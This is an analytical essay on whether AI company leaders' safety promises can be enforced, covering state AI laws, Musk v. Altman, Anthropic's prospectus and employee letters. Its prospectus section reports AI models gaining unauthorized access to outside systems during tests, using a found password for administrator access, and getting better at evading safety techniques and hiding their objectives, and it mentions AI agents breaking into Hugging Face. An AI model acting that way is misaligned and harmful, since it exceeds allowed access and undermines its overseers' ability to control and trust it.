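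The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, says OpenAI committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, but didn't do so for its Astra models, a possible violation of SB 53 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). The group can't sue under the law, so it has to persuade the Attorney General to act.

A $1 million fine is small for these companies. At the rate given earlier, Meta earns that much from advertising in a little over two minutes. Hasty, the imaginary careless company, would gladly pay it in exchange for the public's trust. The law may deter companies more through investigations, which can uncover internal documents. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes SB 53 mainly as a way to gather evidence, with companies designing and disclosing their own safety practices and government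 bodies checking their claims.

New York's RAISE Act contains nearly the same ban, with the same exception (New York Legislature, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*), but it takes effect only on 1 January 2027. Under *Section 1427*, the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and again only the Attorney General can sue. To prepare for the law, the state has opened registration for developers, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), and the Attorney General has created a team for AI cases, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*. Illinois has a similar law that starts in 2027.

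Congress could still override state AI laws. A Senate draft from September 2026 would do so while creating a federal duty of care for AI companies and letting the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

### What a public benefit corporation owes

OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both *public benefit corporations*, for-profit companies whose charters name a public purpose. Anthropic's stated purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. Meta and Google aren't public benefit corporations, so Meta's directors have no special duty to pursue the values Zuckerberg states.

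Under the law of Delaware, where both companies are incorporated, directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the public purpose in the charter. They don't have to put the purpose first. Courts will accept a decision if the directors were informed and had no conflict of interest, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. For example, Anthropic's board could release a profitable model that many safety researchers opposed, and defend the release as a way to pay for research that benefits humanity.

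Only shareholders, not the public, can enforce the duty. In a private company, those who sue must together own at least 2 percent of the shares, which was almost $20 billion worth when Anthropic was valued at close to $1 trillion. In a listed company, $2 million worth is enough. A stock market listing would therefore let thousands more investors sue over Anthropic's purpose, though most of them would probably care more about its profits. Directors would rarely have to pay damages, so a successful suit would be more likely to end in a court order.

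OpenAI's nonprofit foundation owns about a quarter of the company, more than enough to sue. But it also appoints the company's directors and can replace them without going to court.

OpenAI also made firmer commitments when it restructured in 2025. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, had to clear the change, and signed a binding agreement that requires an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). Bonta obtained this commitment because OpenAI needed his approval. The same promise in an essay would be much harder to enforce.

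### Musk v. Altman

The biggest legal test of an AI company's founding promises ended without a decision on whether the company had broken them. When OpenAI launched as a nonprofit in 2015, its founders wrote that they wanted to benefit humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Musk, one of the founders, gave OpenAI $38 million in its first years. After he left, OpenAI created a for-profit arm, and he sued in 2024.

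Musk accused Altman and Greg Brockman, another founder, of turning to moneymaking without his knowledge, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). His two main claims were breach of charitable trust, meaning that the defendants had put money given for a charitable purpose to other uses, and unjust enrichment, meaning that they had profited at the charity's expense. Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, was also a defendant.

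Musk wanted $134 billion according to The Decoder (2026), or $150 billion according to *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026). He also wanted the court to remove Altman from the board and end OpenAI's for-profit status, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*.

Bonta could have brought a similar case himself, since state attorneys general usually enforce charitable promises. His office declined to join Musk's suit in April 2025 because it didn't see how the suit served California's public interest, as Mathew (2025) reported in *California attorney general declines to join Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI*.

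The trial took place in Oakland in the spring of 2026. Over three weeks, the jury heard from Musk, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, according to *Jury says Elon Musk was too late in case against Sam Altman*. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, repeatedly said, "You can't steal a charity." He compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop takes over the building and sells the Picassos, the Daily Journal reports. OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk had attached no conditions to his donations and that the company had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind. The founders also said he had known about their plans all along.

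Their last point decided the case. On 18 May, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. He had known of the restructuring plans by 2021 and had three years to act, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026). The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding the same day and dismissed the claims. The question of timing came first on the verdict form, so the jurors never decided whether anyone had broken a promise.

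Musk called the result a technicality and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit. Fortune (2026) reports that Gonzalez Rogers suggested he would struggle, because when he learned of the plans is a question of fact, and she had seen enough evidence to be "prepared to dismiss on the spot". Appeals courts seldom overturn such findings. Even if the Ninth Circuit did, Musk would probably win only another chance to argue that OpenAI had broken its promise.

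Deadlines for suing make promises about the distant future especially hard to enforce. A company may abandon its mission gradually over ten years. A donor who sues after the first small change may be unable to prove that anything serious has happened, but may miss the deadline by waiting for better proof. Announcing each change openly is good for readers, but it also makes it easier to show later that everyone knew, which can leave a founding promise unenforceable.

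A ruling for Musk would have helped donors more than readers of OpenAI's announcement. Because Musk had given money, he could argue that the founders' words were the terms of his gift. Someone who had only read the announcement, or joined the company because of it, would still have needed a different legal claim.

### Can a warning be used against the company that gives it?

Four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco on 12 November 2026, asking the court to stop them from developing the most advanced models. The nonprofits claim that five practices, including building superintelligence and letting AI systems improve themselves, are unlawful under California's Unfair Competition Law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). A day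 after the filing, no court had ruled and no defendant had responded.

Much of the early part of Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) consists of quotations from AI leaders, including Altman's 2015 joke about the end of the world, Amodei's estimate of a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly", and Musk's comparison of AI development to "summoning the demon". It also quotes Anthropic's prospectus on risks that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover.

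The plaintiffs here argue that the companies told the truth, whereas officials in the state suits argue that OpenAI misled people. The plaintiffs write that "Defendants are not wrong" and use the warnings as evidence that the companies knew about the danger and went ahead. Courts generally let a plaintiff use an opponent's own statements in this way, so a sincere warning that breaks no law can still help someone win a case.

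The plaintiffs would also have to show that the practice cost them money or property, which the Unfair Competition Law requires of private parties who sue. Nonprofits may be able to do this by counting staff time spent fighting the practice, as the California Supreme Court allowed in a 2023 case against the insurer Aetna. The plaintiffs would then have to persuade a judge that developing a technology is an unfair business practice even though legislators have chosen to regulate it rather than ban it. A judge may well leave that question to the legislature.

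If such suits succeed, leaders will have a reason to say less about danger. Suppose publishing a warning is worth 5 to a leader who believes it, because he also wants the public to prepare, and 3 to one who only wants publicity. If the expected legal cost is 1, both publish. If it is 4, only the believer does, so a warning is good evidence of sincerity. If it is 6, neither does. Legal risk could therefore make warnings more credible, provided it is not large enough to deter sincere leaders too.

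The cost of these statements is probably still low. Saying less didn't keep Meta out of the suit. The strongest remark the plaintiffs quote from Zuckerberg near the start of their complaint is a mild one about "safety concerns" and keeping control of superintelligence. Altman's most quotable warnings are more than ten years old, and he can't withdraw them. Staying quiet is also risky, because Florida and California are suing OpenAI over what it allegedly concealed.

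Critics of SB 53 similarly worry that the safest way to avoid a misleading statement about catastrophic risk is to say nothing about it. The law's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith reduces this danger. Large developers also can't stay silent, because SB 53 requires them to publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new model. Lawyers' caution is more likely to affect statements the law doesn't require, such as a chief executive's estimate of the odds of disaster.

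### From unenforceable to enforceable

The order below is approximate, and courts have not yet tested most of these routes on a vision essay. The last two statements come from formal documents, where the same leaders have much less freedom.

| Statement | Who could sue | What they would have to prove | What the company could face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zuckerberg, 2025: "We believe in putting this power in people's hands" | In practice, nobody | No proof would be enough, because this is puffery | Nothing |
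| Altman, 2025: 2026 would bring "systems that can figure out novel insights" | Investors who traded because of it; the SEC | Altman didn't believe it, or hid facts that undermined it | Investors' losses; SEC fines |
| Pachocki, 2026: OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed" | California's Attorney General | It was materially misleading when he published it, and not a reasonable statement in good faith | Up to $1 million per violation |
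| Altman, 2025: "the average query uses about 0.34 watt-hours" | The FTC; state officials; customers who lost money because of it | The figure was misleading and mattered to customers | A court order; in California, up to $2,500 per violation in a suit by officials |
| Amodei, 2026, on access for evaluators: "unilaterally committing to this step now" | California's Attorney General | Anthropic wasn't taking the step, or never intended to | Up to $1 million per violation |
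| OpenAI's commitment to publish risk assessments, if it is part of its framework | California's Attorney General | OpenAI didn't publish them; intent doesn't matter | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Anthropic's prospectus, 2026, on insurance and "the scale of harm that could result from a catastrophic AI-related incident" | Anyone who buys shares covered by the prospectus | It was materially false or misleading; intent doesn't matter | Investors' losses |

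## Do companies say the same thing to investors under legal liability?

A company that sells shares to the public must describe itself in a prospectus, and an AI company's prospectus covers some of the same subjects as its leader's essays. A mistake in an essay usually has few consequences, but people who buy the shares can sue over a false statement in the prospectus, even if nobody meant to deceive them. A reader can compare the two to see which of the leader's claims the company repeats when it could be sued for getting them wrong.

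Anthropic offers the best chance to test this. It submitted a confidential draft to the SEC on 1 June 2026 and made its filing public on 26 October. On 18 November, it priced 980 million shares at $83 each, or $81.3 billion in all (Anthropic, 2026). Buyers can't recover more than they paid, so $81.3 billion is roughly the most that a false statement in the prospectus could cost. A real award would be much smaller because it would cover only the losses that the statement caused, but it could still far exceed the $1 million per violation that California can seek under SB 53.

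In September, The State of AI argued that existential risk had for five years been "an unusually cheap thing for Anthropic to discuss", and that the company would now have to discuss it in a document signed by its officers and directors.

### Why a prospectus has its own bias

Lawyers who draft a prospectus worry about leaving out a risk, because buyers can sue over the omission, while an unnecessary warning does the company almost no harm. Promises are also risky, because buyers may later argue that the company never intended to keep them. So even a sincere company will sound gloomier and less committed in its prospectus than in its essays.

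*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that warnings take up about 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages. Chakravorti (2026) objects in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that the company writes little about the risks to everyone else. That focus follows from the purpose of a prospectus, which is to tell buyers how they might lose money. The filing includes human extinction because it could hurt the business.

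Because of this bias, a reader can learn much less from a missing promise than from one that appears. Suppose the lawyers for Careful, the company that would delay an unsafe model, let it keep a promise to slow down in 20 percent of cases, while Hasty's prospectus contains one in 2 percent of cases. A reader who starts out undecided between the two should be 91 percent confident that the company is Careful after finding the promise. If the promise is missing, that confidence should fall only from 50 to 45 percent. The reverse is true of warnings, since a general warning is weak evidence but the absence of an obvious one would be alarming.

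Lawyers have no reason to invent an incident, however, so specific facts about what has already gone wrong are more informative than general warnings.

### Human extinction

In his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote about the danger in the first person. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes him as saying "I believe we are entering a rite of passage" and as saying that humanity is about to receive "almost unimaginable power". Nolan reports that Amodei has put the chance of AI destroying humanity between 10 and 25 percent.

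In the equivalent sentence of the prospectus, Anthropic writes that "[c]oncerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers" that advanced AI without proper safeguards could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (quoted in full in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*, 2026). Strictly, Anthropic asserts only that some people are worried, which would be true even if its leaders disagreed with them. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, had been much blunter in September, when he wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" (quoted in The State of AI).

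In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) also notices the grammar. He complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk briefly and only in the passive voice, and treats alignment mostly as an ordinary technical problem. He thinks the company is playing down the danger "quite a lot". By contrast, Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, calls Anthropic the first company in modern history to go to such extremes in its risk factors.

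Mowshowitz compares the prospectus with how Anthropic's own people usually talk, while Mills compares it with other companies' prospectuses. Mowshowitz's comparison is more useful for judging the essays. The mere presence of the warning is weaker evidence than it looks, because Amodei's essays had made it nearly compulsory. A company could hardly leave the subject out after its chief executive had publicly given such odds of disaster.

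The incidents in the prospectus are harder to dismiss. Mills reports that four Anthropic models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during security tests. One found a password, used it to gain administrator access and reached someone's personal information. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks. Nolan reports that Anthropic also told investors its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". These disclosures support the essays' claim that control is already a real problem. They hurt Anthropic less than they might have, because it had already published some of the incidents.

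### Slowing down

Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, sounds at first like an offer to slow down. He gave two reasons for changing his mind about the speed of AI development. The first was that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its next generation. The second was that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. He feared that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

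He had thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling powerful ones. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. With today's models, he believed an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk.

The essay's plan has three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each leading company gives an outside team, such as the research group METR, access like an employee's. The team checks that the company follows its safety commitments, and reports incidents.
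- **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Some of this would need government help, because it is legally difficult for competitors to agree on such things.
- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

The only commitment Anthropic made on its own was to the evaluators, so the "we" in "We must slow the pace" means the industry. Amodei also wrote that pacing doesn't mean halting training, and that coordinated pacing would let companies do the safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

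Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as taking this position, with Anthropic committing to have the evaluators but the rest having to apply across the industry. So the filing, like the essay, doesn't commit Anthropic to slowing down alone. Anthropic had set this condition before either document appeared. Fortune (2026) reported that in June, when discussing the findings of its *When AI builds itself*, the company supported a pause only if "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" agreed to the same terms.

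This consistency counts in Amodei's favor, because he didn't offer the public a sacrifice and then take it back when addressing investors. It doesn't show whether he expects the slowdown to happen, because a leader who only wanted credit for the idea could set the same condition, confident that the others would never agree.

Anthropic's promise to give evaluators access gained the most credibility from being made to investors as well as in public. Anthropic took a legal risk by telling investors this if it didn't intend to do it, though it can still change its mind later.

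### AI that builds AI

The essay and the prospectus differ most on *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems design and train their own successors. In September, Amodei wrote that this could outpace people's ability to control AI, and so "must be pursued very carefully, if at all". Mowshowitz says the prospectus makes it the core business plan. Anthropic calls it "closing the loop" and, by his account, claims that the company will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this.

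If he is right, Anthropic told the public that perhaps nobody should do this, and told investors that it has to. Amodei could believe both. He might prefer that no company closed the loop, but think that Anthropic can't abstain while its competitors are trying. The investors' version is still better evidence of what Anthropic will do, because shareholders could sue if the company had described a plan it didn't have.

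Anthropic added more on the subject in an amended filing on 2 November. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), picks out several new statements:

- Anthropic may soon reach the threshold for AI-driven acceleration in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages dangerous capabilities. No existing model has crossed it.
- The company has failed to notice large accelerations in its own research in time, and may do so again.
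- It doesn't plan to let Claude design frontier models entirely by itself without effective human oversight, and is considering a change to its policy to keep people in control.

The report mentions the sceptics' objection that a prospectus is also a sales document, and that a model about to improve itself is attractive to investors. That is a fair objection to the statement about the threshold, which an investor could take as good news. It doesn't apply to the admission that Anthropic had missed earlier accelerations, because nobody would pay more for a company that can't tell how fast it is progressing. Legal liability can make a company disclose this kind of fact. The statement about oversight is reassuring but not binding, since a company can drop a plan and "considering" commits it to nothing.

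### Giving up revenue

Amodei wrote in September that Anthropic had "tried to prioritize caution over speed and prudence over profit". The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes only a duty to "balance" profit against its other obligations. This is a weaker commitment, but the wording is standard for Delaware public benefit corporations, so it reveals little about Anthropic in particular.

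The description of how Anthropic releases models is more useful. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) reports that the company decides case by case and may delay a release, restrict access or withhold a model. The word "may" leaves Anthropic free to do none of these. Under its separate safety policy, the chief executive and one other officer normally make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is good enough. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve if the case for going ahead rests heavily on the argument that other companies' AI is dangerous anyway. Outside shareholders can enforce the trust's terms only if they have held at least 10 percent of the relevant votes for a year.

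Sharma suggests that boards work out what a 90-day delay would cost before they approve a launch. By a rough estimate, Anthropic could easily afford one such delay. Mowshowitz puts its third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion and its cash at $131 billion. If a delay cost a tenth of a quarter's revenue, Anthropic would lose about $1.7 billion, or 1.3 percent of that cash. The share sale then brought in another $79 billion before fees.

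Repeatedly delaying a new model would be harder. Mills reports $750 billion in computing commitments, and some of the contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand. These installment costs make each month without a new model harder to afford, so they don't signal restraint. Anthropic also acknowledged to investors that its success depends largely on having the best models, and that the models' abilities may "advance more rapidly" than its safety measures.

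Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic is playing down its willingness to bear real costs for safety. It may have done so for fear of putting off investors. More likely, though, it had no firm plan in October to give up a lot of revenue, and would decide about each model when the time came. Hiding such a plan would have been the kind of omission that investors can sue over.

However, Anthropic warned investors that its leaders' public statements could harm the company. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, quotes its admission that they "have attracted, and may continue to attract, criticism from influential political figures". The consequences could include investigations, selective enforcement of rules, and worse treatment over government contracts and employees' visas. Although "may continue" is cautious legal wording, "have attracted" describes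 criticism that had already happened, and Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court. It still told investors that it expected to keep speaking out. That is some evidence that Anthropic is willing to accept harm to its business for its positions, though accepting it for advocacy isn't the same as holding back a profitable model.

### An essay in the quiet period

American law restricted what Amodei could publish in September. A company can't offer shares to the public before it has publicly filed a registration statement, and the SEC counts publicity that stirs up interest in the shares as an offer. If a company breaks this rule, which lawyers call *gun-jumping*, the SEC can delay the sale and buyers may be able to demand their money back. In 2004 Salesforce had to postpone its offering after its chief executive let a *New York Times* reporter follow him around. That same year,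 Google's founders appeared in a *Playboy* interview shortly before the company's offering, and Google added the interview to its prospectus, which made it subject to the usual liability.

A confidential draft doesn't count as a public filing, so these limits still applied to Anthropic all summer. As exceptions, a company may publish a bare notice that it plans to sell shares, as Anthropic (2026) did on 1 June without giving the number of shares or their price, and may keep giving customers ordinary factual information. It may also speak more freely until 30 days before the public filing, as long as it doesn't mention the offering. For Anthropic, that period ended on 26 September. An essay about AI policy published earlier that month would fit this last exception if it didn't mention the share sale.

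Because of its timing, the September essay was more constrained than Amodei's 2024 essays. Anthropic's lawyers had good reason to read it closely, because SEC staff and future shareholders could compare it with the prospectus. Amodei also published *Policy on the AI Exponential* after the confidential draft, in June. The legal limits discourage sales talk much more than warnings, so the lawyers could be partly responsible for a gloomier tone in these months.

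It also means that Anthropic was working on the September essay and the prospectus at about the same time, so the difference between them on recursive self-improvement probably doesn't reflect a change of mind. Critics who see warnings as advertising could call the essay a clever way to promote the shares without mentioning them. The SEC let the sale proceed on schedule, which suggests that it saw no serious violation, but its staff weren't assessing anyone's sincerity.

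Things other than liability also change how a leader talks. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026), Nate Soares, a prominent critic of AI development who posts as So8res, describes a television interview from the same September. Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. According to Soares, Amodei changed the subject, and came closest to answering when he said the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". The prospectus was written in the passive voice, but it addressed extinction more directly than Amodei did on television. He was more cheerful still once he could openly sell the shares. In the video for investors, he spoke of an "age of miracles" and added that Anthropic had to manage the risks carefully, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026).

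### SpaceX and Meta

SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI, raised $75 billion when it went public in June 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Musk has warned about AI for longer than most. He made his "summoning the demon" remark in 2014, before he helped found any AI company. In 2023 he signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and he launched xAI a few months later.

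The obvious test is whether SpaceX repeated Musk's warning to its investors or committed to any slowdown, but either answer would be hard to interpret. Musk's remarks are so famous that lawyers might include the danger in the prospectus whatever he now thinks. If they left it out, SpaceX could reply that investors cared more about rockets and satellites, or that Musk had changed his mind in twelve years. He has also made his case mostly in interviews and short posts, so there is no signed essay from the same months to compare with the prospectus.

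Meta has been public since 2012, so the nearest equivalent to a prospectus is its annual report. An annual report is a milder test than a prospectus, because investors who sue over one usually have to prove that the company knew a statement was misleading or was reckless about it. In its report for 2024, Meta warned that it may have no control over what outsiders do with AI models it has released openly, and that it couldn't guarantee the models wouldn't be used for cyberattacks or to threaten people's safety.

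This doesn't contradict Zuckerberg's August 2026 essay, which argues for spreading superintelligence widely. Meta's lawyers were listing ways openness could go wrong, while Zuckerberg was weighing openness against concentrated power. He had also written in 2025 that Meta would need to be careful about what it released openly, which is close to the lawyers' view. Still, Meta has told its shareholders that it can't police the models it gives away, which is relevant to anyone persuaded by the 2026 essay.

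That leaves one close comparison between an essay and a prospectus, and one loose comparison with an annual report. From these we can learn something about Anthropic and a little about Meta, but almost nothing about AI companies in general. Even if 95 percent of companies contradicted their leaders' essays in their prospectuses, a company picked at random would still have a one in twenty chance of not doing so. Anthropic also wasn't picked at random. Its leader has written more about the danger than the others have, and the company must have expected people to compare the documents. OpenAI's lawyers were working on offering documents in September, according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026), so a second close comparison may follow.

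## Who punishes a leader for breaking a public promise?

Few sentences in a vision essay could lead to a lawsuit. Breaking any other promise hurts the company only if people respond by withdrawing their money, work or support. That requires a promise specific enough to break, and someone who notices the breach, cares about it, and can withhold something the company values.

Punishment fails if any one of these four links fails. In the earlier example, the careless company Hasty gained 10 from being believed and lost 12 when a breach was punished. Hasty broke its word 90 percent of the time, so its average penalty would be 10.8 if every breach were punished. The penalty would therefore deter it from promising only if more than about 93 percent of breaches were punished (10 divided by 10.8). If the four links are independent and equally reliable, each would have to hold about 98 percent of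 the time to reach that rate. If each holds 80 percent of the time, only 41 percent of breaches are punished.

Vague promises, such as OpenAI's to withhold scaling "as needed", fail at the first link whoever is listening. The later links fail in different places for different people:

| Who | What they can withhold | Where the chain tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Subscriptions and contracts | They care most about promises made to them, and may not find an equally good model elsewhere |
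| Investors | Capital | Breaking a safety promise may raise profits |
| Employees | Their work | They may have signed confidentiality agreements or be waiting for shares, and the most worried ones leave |
| Governments | Contracts and approvals | Officials may want the company to break the promise |
| The public | Political support | Most people see little of what a company does, and each has little to withhold |

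### Presidents who back down

Political scientists use the term *audience cost* for the support a leader loses at home by breaking a public commitment. In *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, Tomz (2007) measured it by describing hypothetical crises to Americans in surveys. In the basic comparison, one country invaded its neighbor and the United States did not intervene. Some people read that the president had stayed out from the start, and others that he had threatened to push the invaders back but didn't. Disapproval was 16 percentage points higher in the second group, although the invasion ended the same way. The penalty was larger when the president had escalated further before backing down, and politically active citizens were especially likely to impose it.

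A safety promise usually commits a company to hold back, so a closer comparison is a president who promises to stay out of a conflict and then sends troops. In *Commitment and Consistency in Audience Costs Theory*, Levy, McKoy, Poast and colleagues (2015) found that such a president loses support, but less than one who backs down from a threat. Part of the difference came from how people treated new information in the two cases. An AI leader who abandons a promise to slow down will probably cite new information too, such as a competitor's progress.

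The size of the penalty for breaking a promise matters less than how it compares with what the leader would lose by keeping it. In *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, Trager and Vavreck point out that Tomz didn't compare what a leader loses by backing down with what a leader loses by going to war. If a company would lose $2 billion by delaying a model and $1 billion in goodwill by breaking its promise to delay, it has a financial reason to break the promise.

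The public probably punishes companies less than it punishes presidents. Tomz found preliminary evidence that citizens object to empty threats because they care about the reputation of their country or its leader. Few people outside Meta care about its reputation in that way. Voters can also remove a president, while the public has no such power over Zuckerberg, who controls Meta.

The people who could punish a leader for breaking a promise may not even hear about it. *Democratic Peace, Domestic Audience Costs, and Political Communication* (Potter and Baum, 2010) argues that audience costs depend on a free press, because the public otherwise has no reliable way to learn how a leader's foreign policy turned out. Reporters can usually find out whether a president sent troops, but it is much harder for them to learn whether a company cut a safety test short.

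### Investors punish some wrongs much more than others

Markets can punish a company more severely than the law does. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) studied 585 companies that the SEC pursued for financial misrepresentation between 1978 and 2002. Legal penalties averaged $23.5 million per company. The reputational loss, meaning the value of lower future sales and higher contracting and financing costs, was more than 7.5 times as large.

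They estimated this loss by taking the fall in a company's market value and subtracting the legal penalties and the part of the fall that only corrected a price the false accounts had inflated. For every dollar of inflation, a company lost that dollar and another $3.08, of which $2.71 was lost reputation, according to a summary by the University of Washington, where Karpoff teaches. Because the reputation loss is whatever remains after the subtraction, it may include the effect of other bad news that investors learned at the same time. Regulators had caught all 585 companies, so the study can't show how often the chain fails because nobody notices.

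When a company's false accounts are exposed, its share price unsurprisingly falls, because the investors it deceived set that price. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, examined whether it matters who the victim is. They used British cases because regulators there made a single public announcement with full information about the penalty. Elsewhere, news of an investigation often comes out in stages, which makes it hard to match each fall in the share price to a particular piece of news.

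On average, reputational losses were nearly nine times the fines, but investors imposed them only when a firm had harmed its customers or investors, not third parties (people who didn't trade with it). On these averages, a firm fined £1 million loses about £10 million in all if it cheated its customers, but about £1 million if it harmed third parties. In a 2011 version of the paper, Armour and colleagues reported that the announcement of a fine for harming third parties had, "if anything, a weakly positive effect" on the share price. Perhaps investors had feared a larger fine.

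Most promises about catastrophic risk are meant to protect third parties. A terrorist could use an AI model to start an epidemic that kills people who never used the model. Zuckerberg's promise of a private mode is to its future users, who could leave if they learned that Meta was reading their conversations. His water pledges mostly benefit people who live near data centers. Many of them may use Meta's products, but they have less reason than users of the private mode to quit over a breach. If AI companies are like British financial firms, the market will enforce the private mode much better than the water pledges or the safety tests.

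In a VoxEU column about their results, Armour and his coauthors conclude that regulators should fine firms much more for wrongs against third parties, because the market doesn't punish these wrongs. California's frontier AI law doesn't follow this advice. It caps fines at $1 million per violation, which is small for the kind of promise that investors are likely to ignore.

The British result may not fully apply to AI companies. Customers can learn from what a company does to third parties. A bank that read about OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face might hesitate to let those agents into its own systems. AI companies also rely heavily on a small group of researchers, many of whom say they took the job because they care about what happens to everyone else.

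### Employees and the letter of July 2026

Employees are more likely than outsiders to notice a breach, and they have power over a company because losing them to competitors would hurt it. After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. But they used their power to protect a leader from the board that was supposed to hold him to the company's mission. Many also owned shares that would have lost value if OpenAI had collapsed.

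People who leave over a broken promise have had less effect. A resignation can embarrass a company, but it also removes someone who would have objected the next time. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20 percent of its computing power to a team called Superalignment, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team that month and, according to The Next Web, has since broken up a successor team.

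Staff who stay may not be free to speak. Soon after Leike left, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking for protection from retaliation. They said broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns outside their companies, as the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* reports.

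A much larger group signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement published on 28 July 2026. It asks the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary, as Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. On the first day, the list of signers had 1,134 entries, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta, according to a copy akrolsmir (2026) saved in *Pacing the Frontier*. A few days later, Willison gave the total as 1,324.

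Signing probably carried little risk for most of these people. Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief AI scientist, Shengjia Zhao, all signed, and Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. An Anthropic engineer who signed was therefore agreeing with his chief executive. Still, 267 of the first-day signers, almost a quarter, withheld their names, which suggests that some expected trouble at work or elsewhere.

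The statement doesn't punish anyone, since the signers asked Washington for help and didn't threaten to quit. But it could make punishment easier later. Employees who think the company should slow down will probably keep quiet if they believe hardly anyone agrees, and hundreds of them now know that their colleagues do. OpenAI's pledge to withhold scaling "as needed" is too vague for outsiders to enforce, but the OpenAI employees who signed are among the few people who could tell when it was needed.

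Jacob Coxon of Anthropic signed in July and resigned on 8 September. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he wrote that many AI executives "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but that he heard the same people express fear privately. If he is right, the public warnings understate what the leaders believe, the opposite of what critics of "doom marketing" suspect.

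Coxon told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. Giving up those shares makes it more likely that he meant what he wrote, although he still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. But he also said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors. He worried that the pressure to race would eventually make it do so. His resignation is good evidence that he had this fear, but it isn't evidence that Anthropic had already broken a promise.

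### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators can help with the second link, noticing, only if employees can talk to them. This is why OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers matters. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), the Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October 2026 that the company had dismissed them for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organization.

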